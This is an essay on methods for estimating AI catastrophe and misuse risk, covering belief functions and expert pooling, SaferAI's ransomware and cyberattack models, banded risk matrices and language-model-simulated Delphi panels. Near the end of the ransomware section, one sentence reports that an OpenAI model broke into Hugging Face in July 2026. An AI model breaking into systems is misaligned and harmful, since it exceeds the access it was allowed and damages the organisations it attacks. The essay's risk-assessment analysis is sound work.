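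Lohn applies this to the forecasters whose estimates of extinction differed by a factor of 250. The two groups could have had exactly the same belief:

| Group | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

In that case the two groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but he expects that the concerned group had a higher C and the skeptics a higher N, judging by the arguments each found convincing. Nobody asked either group for triplets, so we can't tell from their probabilities whether he is right.

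### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. Before combining their estimates, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

Under full certainty, the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will occur. The triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the analyst multiplies each part of one by each part of the other:

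| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 (agreement) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agreement) |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Belief, plausibility and probability are all 4.2%. Yager's rule moves the conflict to ignorance instead, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

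Under full ignorance, the experts have no evidence against catastrophe and simply don't know the rest. Their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: don't know (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| A: don't know (0.85) | 0.17 | 0.68 |

"Don't know" is compatible with catastrophe, so there is no conflict. Three of the four cells count toward catastrophe, and under both rules they sum to 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32. The combined triplet is [0.32, 0, 0.68], which gives a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%.

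The interpretation of the remainder matters even more in a larger panel. For ten experts who are each 15% certain of an outcome, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%, if the remaining 85% is treated as ignorance, but only about 1 in 34 million if it is treated as belief that the outcome will not happen.

It may seem odd that 15% and 20% combine to 4.2%. With no ignorance, Dempster's rule matches Bayes' theorem with a starting probability of 50%, so each expert counts as having found evidence that pushed the estimate down. If the experts' figures are conclusions that they reached from some other shared starting point, Bayes' theorem gives

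combined odds = (A's odds × B's odds) ÷ starting odds.

The combined probability is 28% with a starting point of 10%, but 81% with a starting point of 1%, because two people have separately found strong reasons to raise a low estimate. A 50% starting point is hard to defend for human extinction, and a reader who sees only the combined triplet won't know that the analyst used one.

### Independence

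All these calculations assume that the experts' evidence is independent. If ten AI researchers have read the same papers, multiplying their answers counts those papers ten times.

Lohn recommends a different method, logarithmic pooling, for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. The analyst takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to one. In his example, the analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% to ignorance, which turns the full-certainty triplets into [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The methods then give:

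| Method | Combined triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | 7.8% | 58% |
| Yager's rule | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] | 7.6% | 59% |
| Logarithmic pooling | [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] | 5.2% | 75% |

Pooling keeps the belief between the two experts' figures of 4.5% and 6%, which makes sense if they have no separate evidence to add. But zeros can distort the result. If A's triplet is [0.15, 0, 0.85] and B's is [0.2, 0.8, 0], the geometric means of the second and third parts are both zero. Rescaling then gives [1, 0, 0], which makes the panel completely certain of catastrophe even though the experts were only 15% and 20% certain.

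Dempster's rule can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that the next AI disaster will be a cyberattack and 1% certain that it will be a pandemic, while another is 99% certain of a war and 1% certain of a pandemic. The rule discards the conflicting judgments and makes a pandemic certain, because it is the only outcome both experts consider possible. Yager's rule would result in almost total ignorance, which better describes this panel. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results as an important shortcoming.

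### From a triplet back to a probability

The formula p = C ÷ (C + N) fails when nobody has evidence against an outcome. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] knows next to nothing, but the formula gives a probability of 100%. It gives the same answer for both experts under full ignorance. For total ignorance, [0, 0, 1], it requires dividing by zero.

The formula in effect divides ignorance between the two outcomes in proportion to the evidence already available for each. In the die example, this means assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, which is reasonable if someone picked the visible sides at random. There is less reason to think that what people don't know about AI resembles what they do know. *The intersection probability* calls the formula the relative belief transform and lists it as one of several ways to get a probability from a belief function.

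A common alternative is to split ignorance evenly, which gives a probability of C + I/2, halfway between belief and plausibility. According to *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015), the usual justification is that someone with no reason to favor any possibility should treat them all as equally likely.

| Triplet | C ÷ (C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|
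| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 49.9% |
| Skeptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 49.95% |
| Expert A, full ignorance: [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 100% | 57.5% |
| [0, 0, 1] | Undefined | 50% |

If ignorance is split evenly, the two triplets that Lohn used to illustrate a 250-fold disagreement give probabilities that differ only by a factor of two. To keep a probability of 0.1% under that split, a skeptic could report at most 0.2% ignorance, and few people would claim to know that much about the year 2100.

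Even splitting is flawed because its answer depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. If each hidden side of the die could be a star, a circle or a blank, a star gets a third of the ignorance instead of half, and its probability falls from 42% to 33%. Under total ignorance, even splitting gives catastrophe a probability of 50% if the outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 67% if the analyst divides catastrophe into "mass death" and "economic collapse".

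### Pearl's objections

Lohn calls the computer scientist Judea Pearl a frequent critic of belief functions, but quotes his remark that they "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". The remark comes from the abstract of Pearl's *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). In the next sentence, Pearl objects that the available methods for turning evidence into a basis for decisions "cannot make use of this richness" and that simpler methods compete with them.

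Pearl's central point is that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a part is to be faulty, and replacing only the parts proven faulty could be a bad policy. Similarly, an official preparing for an AI catastrophe wants to know how likely it is, not just how likely the evidence is to prove that it will happen.

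He illustrates the difference with a bet on a sandwich. Mary has made either ham or turkey, Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning. But while the filling is unknown, his belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win. If he learns the filling, his belief rises to 50%, whether it's ham or turkey. Someone who made decisions by belief might therefore pay to find out the filling, although the answer can't change Paul's chance of winning.

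Pearl also denies that the gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. In one puzzle, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. A jailer truthfully tells prisoner 1 that prisoner 2 is innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could also have truthfully named prisoner 3, and nobody knows how the jailer would have chosen. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule makes belief and plausibility both exactly 1/2, so the gap disappears even though the jailer's way of choosing is still unknown. Kyburg, in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, found more generally that updating on uncertain evidence by Dempster-Shafer methods never produces wider intervals than Bayesian updating and can produce narrower ones.

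If-then statements cause further difficulties, and many arguments about AI risk depend on them. Suppose a claim is 90% certain if some condition holds and 70% certain if it doesn't. By common sense, belief in the claim should be at least 70%, but the encoding that was usual when Pearl wrote gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%.

Some later theorists have kept belief functions but given up Dempster's rule. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) takes this approach and argues that most of Pearl's criticism, except a point about updating, doesn't apply to the new version. This defense doesn't help much with Lohn's worked examples, because the analyst in them combines experts' judgments using Dempster's rule or close relatives of it.

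### The new numbers are also subjective

Lohn admits that belief and plausibility are, like probability, attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He thinks they could be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if it's easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what the expert says.

The reliability figure strongly affects the plausibility. In the example above, Dempster's rule gave a plausibility of 58% when the analyst considered both experts 30% reliable. At 90% reliability, the plausibility would be about 9%. Nobody has a record of these experts' past catastrophe forecasts that an analyst could use to choose between the two reliability figures.

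Ignorance is also harder to measure for AI catastrophes than for the die. Anyone can count the die's three hidden sides because they know it has six. One question Lohn suggests is what fraction of the necessary information an expert has, but an expert on AI catastrophes doesn't know how much information is necessary. The question "How certain are you that it will happen?" can also be confusing. If it is about an ordinary coin landing heads, the correct answer under the theory is 50%, but many people would say they aren't certain at all.

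In their review, *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) note that methods of this kind rely heavily on subjective inputs and lack universal calibration standards. A wide gap between belief and plausibility also makes an expert harder to prove wrong. If someone makes 100 forecasts, each with a belief of 20% and a plausibility of 90%, any number of events from 20 to 90 would seem to fit.

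High plausibility figures need particular caution, because plausibility is high whenever there is little evidence against something, and there is little evidence against many dangers that nobody has investigated. Lohn expects that widespread ignorance may produce alarmingly high figures and motivate more aggressive policy.

### Ranges and distributions

A simpler option is the interval that Wilson and colleagues recommend, such as 25% to 50%. It resembles the triplet [0.25, 0.5, 0.25], which has a belief of 25% and a plausibility of 50%. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* explains that one can always read belief as a lower probability and plausibility as the matching upper probability, although some sets of probabilities have bounds that no belief function can reproduce. Lohn warns that this reading can fail once an analyst combines conflicting evidence.

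Ranges are easier to calculate with. If an attack has a 25% to 50% chance of happening and a 10% to 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the overall chance is between 2.5% and 10%. A panel can also report the range from its lowest estimate to its highest without assuming independence. If two experts estimate 15% and 20%, the range is 15% to 20%, which excludes results such as 4% or 32%.

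An honest range may be too wide to help. The expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would have to say "0.1% to 99.7%". Pearl similarly complains that ranges updated by ordinary probability tend to become very broad in practice. Which end of the range to use depends on the purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a safety limit may require conservative, upper-bound estimates, while lower-bound or directional estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguards to develop first.

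A full distribution also shows which values within the range are more credible. It distinguishes a well-informed estimate of 25% from a poorly informed one, just as it distinguishes the ordinary coin from the bent coin that nobody has tossed. Lohn's triplets do much the same, but a distribution requires no new theory. Touzet and colleagues describe a series of increasingly detailed analyses, from the worst case to a family of risk curves that show both the probability of each level of harm and the confidence in those probabilities.

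Lohn objects to distributions because analysts have to choose a shape, such as a bell curve, and can rarely justify the choice. Kutej and Rass likewise warn that a precise distribution can look misleadingly objective when knowledge is poor. This criticism is fair, but the triplet avoids choosing a shape only by leaving out the information the shape would convey. For a policymaker who wants something better than a single number, a range with written reasons for and against seems the safest choice. It would keep the most useful part of Lohn's proposal, asking separately about the evidence on each side, without requiring Dempster's rule.

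### Decisions still need one probability

Bayesians reply that anyone who has to act must eventually weigh the outcomes, and that calculating expected loss requires a single probability for each outcome. Some leading belief-function theorists agree that decisions require probabilities. Philippe Smets, who developed the even-split method, held in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) that people can reason with belief functions but must construct a probability when they have to decide.

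Belief and plausibility can sometimes make that step unnecessary. In the earlier cost calculation, a $1 billion measure that removed a tenth of the extinction risk was worthwhile above a probability of about 1 in 800,000. Even the belief in the skeptics' hypothetical triplet, 0.05%, is far above that threshold, so the measure is worthwhile however the ignorance is divided. A $10 trillion halt to AI development had a threshold of 1.25%, which falls between the skeptics' belief and their plausibility of about 50%. Lohn's formula gives 0.1% and an even split gives 25%, so whether the halt is worthwhile depends on which formula is used.

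Pearl suggested keeping the experts' evidence separate from this choice. He would treat a triplet as a description of evidence and use it to update a probability that someone has openly stated beforehand. The evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by (C + I) ÷ (N + I). Under full ignorance, expert A's triplet multiplies them by 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, and expert B's by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If their evidence is independent, an official who began at 1% would move to about 1.5%, and one who began at 10% would move to 14%. Both officials could accept the same expert evidence and still see that they disagree about the starting probability.

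## A ransomware model that splits one estimate into many

The Delphi panel's 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks combines many guesses into one number. Each expert had to consider how many people would attack, how often they would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, but the survey recorded only the result. An alternative is to ask about each of these separately and combine the answers by computer. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project from SaferAI, an organization that researches how to manage AI risk.

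One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals encrypt a firm's files and demand money to unlock them. It is the only model for which human experts estimated the effect of AI. For the other eight, the estimates came from language models simulating experts.

### Six steps and four factors

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method in six steps:

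1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that people can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
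6. Combine the answers into a distribution of total damage.

In the ransomware scenario, the attackers are criminal groups of about ten people with resources of about $1 million. They target firms with 75 to 250 employees and hope for an average ransom of about $100,000. The expected damage is a product of four factors:

damage per year = groups × attempts per group per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

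The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step an attack has to get through. The team drew the list of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of the tactics that real attackers use.

Estimating the factors separately is useful because different causes call for different responses. If AI mainly draws new criminals into ransomware, that is a problem for the police. If it mainly helps criminals complete one step of an attack, firms can strengthen their defenses at that step. Two experts who disagree about the total can also find out which factor they disagree about.

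### The baseline

The team estimated the baseline from figures published by security companies, government agencies and the press, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the result. Some of the values were:

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
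| Chance of encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance that the firm pays | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Seven other steps have most likely values between 50% and 90%. Each percentage assumes that the attackers have already completed the earlier steps.

The team estimated the number of groups by applying a series of rough fractions. It assumed that about 700 gangs rent ransomware from larger criminal operators and that 200 of these have around ten members. It also assumed that 40% of the 200 attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs left break in by the route in the scenario. This gives 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9, which the team rounded to 10.

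The second 40% is especially doubtful. Other sources the team consulted reported data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, although in some of those cases the gang may have stolen data without encrypting anything. Replacing 40% with 90% would raise the baseline to about 21 groups and roughly double the total damage.

The team compared three estimates of the number of attempts per year. It thought a group of ten could manage about 150 attacks. Working backward from known successes gave 350, and assuming that a group needs one paid ransom a month to stay motivated gave 400. The team settled on 200. The two higher estimates assume that 10% of attacks succeed technically, but the team's most likely values for the steps before payment multiply to only 6.4%, which would raise those estimates to about 550 and 625, above the top of the range in the table. An error in the chance of success can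 therefore also distort the estimated number of attempts, even though the model treats the two as separate factors.

Multiplying the most likely values for all the steps gives a 1.9% chance that an attempt ends in a paid ransom, so

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.019 ≈ 38 ransoms a year.

At $100,000 each, the criminals would collect about $3.8 million, and the firms would also have to pay for repairing their systems.

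### From benchmark scores to real attacks

The team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, to describe what an AI can do. Cybench consists of tasks from hacking competitions and lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from bug bounty programs, which reward people for reporting flaws. No data link scores on either benchmark to the success of real criminals, so the experts have to estimate that link themselves.

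An earlier pilot showed how hard this is. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop about one step in an attack on a large company, creating working malware (harmful software). The organizers invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. The organizers then dropped answers from two of the seven who had misunderstood the questions.

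Professional forecasters had estimated that attackers without AI had a 25% chance of success. The workshop's experts raised this to 30–35% for attackers with the AI of the time, and to 40–65% for attackers with an AI that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks.

The second range is wide mainly because the experts talked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought competition tasks were too tidy to reveal much about real malware development, where many problems are connected. Their estimates for one of the harder tasks, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, were:

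| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the two groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. The final average of all five answers, 48%, was at least six points away from every individual answer. With so few people, this pattern could be chance, but it would also appear if experts simply adopted the first good argument they heard.

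Murray and colleagues concluded that more competition tasks wouldn't settle the disagreement. They recommended trials that measure uplift directly, by comparing how well people perform an attack step with and without AI.

### The human panel

Experts in the ransomware study had much more time and many more questions to answer. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. To limit the work, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

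The panel followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds of estimates. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those bounds. Murray and colleagues say such a process takes weeks or months.

Some of the best arguments in the discussion were about finding partners and negotiating ransoms rather than hacking. Several experts doubted that AI would bring in many new groups, because they thought the main barrier was being accepted as a partner by a ransomware operator. One operator had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought that newcomers could manage without an operator. The experts were also unsure whether an AI that was good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom, which neither benchmark measures.

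The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the difference arises because probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a 60% chance of success can't double, while the number of groups could increase tenfold.

The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. If nine equally well-informed people disagree, an outlier arguably has a reason to be less sure. For each expert, the team calculated the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the widest ranges always went with the most unusual guesses. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts evidently stayed confident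 when their guesses were far from the average. They weren't necessarily overconfident, because the average could have been wrong.

A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI. The team noticed these problems only because the questions were so specific, and would have missed them if each expert had given a single overall probability.

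### Carrying the uncertainty into the total

Multiplying the best guesses would discard the ranges. Multiplying all the low ends or all the high ends would assume that every factor lies at the same end of its range, which is very unlikely. In the baseline, the low ends give one paid ransom every 80 years and the high ends give more than 4,000 a year, over 300,000 times as many.

A Monte Carlo simulation handles this by drawing a random value for each factor, multiplying the values, and repeating the process many times to produce a distribution of the total. If the baseline factors are independent, a rough calculation that assumes the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve puts 90% of the results within a 150-fold range. That is still very wide, but it represents the uncertainty better than a single number or the two extremes.

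The simulation needs a distribution for every factor, so the team fitted a beta distribution to each expert's best guess, bounds and confidence. Beta distributions can skew in either direction and have fixed limits, so no probability can exceed 100%. Lohn's objection that analysts can rarely justify the shape of a distribution applies here too.

In each round, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's curves. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of the four factors and another thinks it changes nothing. Their totals are 16 times and 1 times the baseline, so the average is 8.5 times. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be only 1.5⁴, or about 5 times, and most rounds would mix the two experts' answers into a combination that neither believes.

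For the human panel, the mean of the resulting distribution was higher than three-quarters of the results. A typical result is therefore well below the mean, and a minority of very high results accounts for much of the expected damage.

### What the models found

With the AI of October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and rose most for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage was higher still with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. These results rest mainly on the simulated experts. The team also picked scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, so the results don't show that AI helps with most cyberattacks.

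In the other two scenarios, espionage by elite state hackers and ransomware against large firms, expected damage fell. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities, they used a type of beta distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline number of groups runs from 1 to 40 with 10 as the most likely value, which gives a mean of 13.5. An estimator who thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 11, but gives a range of only 8 to 14, produces a mean of 11. The mean falls by 19% because the new range leaves out the high values, even though the estimator thinks AI will slightly increase the number of attackers. The simulated experts often narrowed the baseline range in this way.

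No single factor explained the increases. In some scenarios AI mostly raised the chance of success, while in others it raised the number of attackers or the damage per attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to work on first. Comparisons can also mislead, because a narrow range in one scenario can make AI look less dangerous there than in another.

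These estimates also assume AI that is now out of date. For the October 2025 level, the team used the 55% that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored on Cybench and the 12.5% that an older OpenAI model scored on BountyBench. The best-known models had scored just 12.5% on Cybench in May 2024 and about 20% in early 2025. The BountyBench figure was probably too low even then, because the benchmark's public ranking didn't yet include newer models.

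AI has since moved well beyond that level, as an OpenAI model showed when it broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A break-in doesn't translate into a benchmark score, but the estimates for an AI that solves every task are probably now the better guide. Unfortunately, the human experts disagreed most about quantities when making those estimates.

### Small errors in a long chain

Splitting an estimate helps only if people can judge the pieces better than the whole. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attackers must succeed at all of them:

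| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |

Few experts could say whether a step succeeds 70% or 90% of the time, but the total differs by a factor of 3.5.

The overall error is smaller if the errors at each step partly cancel. If each step's true value is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, independently of the others, the overall probability lies between 0.28 and 0.36 in five cases out of eight. But an expert who overestimates criminals' abilities in general will give estimates that are too high at every step, and those errors will compound.

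The steps can also depend on each other. Suppose that half of all firms have such weak defenses that attackers always succeed at every step, while at the other firms they succeed at each step with probability 0.6. The average for each step is still 0.8, but the chance of completing all five is

0.5 × 1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.54,

not 0.33. Attackers who have passed the first step are more likely to be inside a weakly defended firm, so their chance at the second step is 0.85, and by the fifth it has risen to 0.95. The team did ask experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, which is the correct question. But an expert who forgot the condition and answered 0.8 every time would make the total about 40% too low.

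The abilities of an AI model create similar links. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. They say that most current risk models nevertheless assume independence. One reason is the number of links that someone would otherwise have to estimate, usually without data. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* factors, so five factors have 10 possible links and ten have 45. SaferAI's models deal with part of the problem, since all the estimates for one level of AI refer to the same benchmark scores.

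Several workshop participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile with so little evidence, and worried that it would make the results look more accurate than they were. A reasonable rule might be to stop splitting an estimate once people know no more about the parts than about the whole. By that rule, the chance that a firm pays is worth estimating separately, because there are records of payments, but there is less reason to divide an elite spy agency's methods into a dozen steps.

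### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a coarser method with only three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The assessor places the result in a band that covers a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A risk matrix then combines this band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, into a rating from 0 to 9.

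If an assessor gives the three factors 90%, 30% and 2%, the product is 0.54%, or about 1 in 185, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Raising the last factor to 3% keeps the result in that band, but raising it to 4% moves it just into the next one.

Bands make it harder for assessors to claim more precision than they have. All three totals in the five-step example (0.17, 0.33 and 0.59) fall in the same band, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1, so the assessor doesn't need to know which is right. But a safeguard that cut the attackers' chance of success from 59% to 17% wouldn't change the band. SaferAI's method is better suited to comparing safeguards, if its estimates are accurate enough to show the difference.

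The banded method also includes everyday examples to help assessors choose a band, but some are in the wrong band. Seven heads in a row illustrates the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, although its probability is 1 in 128. Three double sixes in a row illustrates the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, although its probability is 1 in 46,656. An assessor who thought an AI disaster was about as likely as those dice rolls would pick a band two levels too high.

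The two methods also differ in how they find scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors go systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect. Murray and colleagues worry that this produces an overwhelming number of scenarios. They instead choose a few representative ones, which is more manageable but can miss others. Participants in the workshop thought totals from such models might be best read as lower bounds, since they leave out the scenarios nobody chose.

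### Checking a model without a disaster

Predictions about ransomware should be easier to check than predictions about extinction, because attacks happen every year. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If real damage doesn't rise, the modelers know something is wrong and can review the model. A vaguer prediction, such as a "significant" rise, is much harder to refute.

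In practice, the records are poor. Criminals publicize their successes but not their failures, victims often keep quiet, and different sources give very different figures for the same year. Jackson and colleagues add that as criminals use AI in more of their work, often in ways outsiders can't see, it becomes harder to establish a baseline for what they would have achieved without it.

A wrong prediction also wouldn't show which factor caused the error. SaferAI's models leave out new defenses firms might adopt in response to AI, and they assume criminals can get around the safeguards on AI models. If damage didn't rise, the experts might have overestimated AI, or they might have been right about AI while firms improved their defenses.

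Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest checking parts of a model. Modelers can vary one input at a time and see how much the total changes, which shows where better data would matter most. They can also see whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. Neither check can show that a model is accurate, since a model can give stable results that are wrong.

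Randomized trials would provide stronger evidence. If experts say that AI raises novices' chance of completing one step from 25% to 50%, researchers can give half of a group of novices access to an AI and compare the two halves' success rates. Such a trial can test only existing AI, and few researchers could run one on elite state hackers.

Workshop participants also wanted modelers to keep a list of every assumption with the evidence for it, and to update the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI. By that standard, the ransomware model needs a new round of estimates. (Malcolm Murray and Anna Katariina Wisakanto are among the authors of the workshop paper, so it is partly a review by people of their own methods, although a fairly frank one.)

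### What regulators ask for

According to Jackson and colleagues, AI companies that sign the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act must model and estimate "systemic" risks using "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and researchers have not agreed on them either.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, is more specific about the harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish their assessments and plans for reducing the risk. The law largely lets the companies choose their methods.

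Expected yearly damage, the main output of SaferAI's models, doesn't show whether a risk meets the definition in California's law. An expected loss of $100 million a year could come from 1,000 attacks that cost $100,000 each, or from a 10% chance of a single $1 billion disaster. Only the disaster would meet the definition. A company would need to know the probability of a very large loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find such extremes hard to estimate intuitively, and suggest modeling them separately.

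A developer that builds the model itself can choose the scenarios, benchmarks and experts, which gives it many ways to reach a reassuring total. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the first version and outside evaluators to challenge it with independent information. They also wanted to bar any organization from auditing a developer to which it sells other services.

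## Language models in place of the expert panel

The human panel for SaferAI's ransomware scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team's post introducing the project. The nine cyberattack models together needed thousands of estimates, so the team had a language model play the experts for the other eight.

Human estimates also go out of date. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. New AI models can change such estimates quickly, but a Delphi study takes months. Experts who return for a second study also remember their earlier answers.

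### How Scalable Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz published their method, Scalable Delphi, in February 2026 and later extended the study. They give a language model five personas: a defensive security specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. All five get the same evidence and go through two Delphi rounds, with the model also acting as mediator. The panel's answer is the average of the final estimates.

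Nobody can observe the true chance that a given criminal will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for failures that would disqualify the method. A good panel should be able to predict similar quantities with known values, and its estimates should get worse when researchers take evidence away. They also compared the simulated panel with human experts, though the humans could be wrong when the two disagree.

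### Predicting benchmark scores

For the known quantities, Lorenz and Fritz used the scores of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks: BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, which has agents write code that exploits known software flaws. They hid one score at a time and had the panel estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. The correlations between the estimated and actual scores were:

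| Benchmark | Scores to predict | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 30 (10 agents on 3 types of task) | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Cybench | 16 (one per agent) | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CyberGym | 12 (one per agent) | Above 0.94 | Above 0.94 |

These correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 concern how well AI agents do on tests, not whether the panel can predict how many criminals will attack or how much damage they will do. The personas also gave only one round of estimates here, so the results don't test the discussion that makes the method a Delphi study.

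A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate numbers, since estimates that were always half the true score would correlate perfectly. But the errors were fairly small. On Cybench, the extended study found errors of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1. When the models had to state the Cybench scores from memory, without seeing the other agents' results, the errors rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points, so the models weren't simply reciting scores from their training data.

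The panel also did better than simple rules, but only one of these comparisons is informative. On BountyBench, predicting the average score for the same type of task gives a correlation of 0.79, so much of the pattern is easy to find. On the other two benchmarks, the simple rule was to predict the average of the remaining agents. If the *n* scores add up to *S* and the hidden one is *x*, this average is

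(S − x) ÷ (n − 1),

which falls as *x* rises. The correlation is therefore exactly −1 whatever the scores are, and almost any method would beat it.

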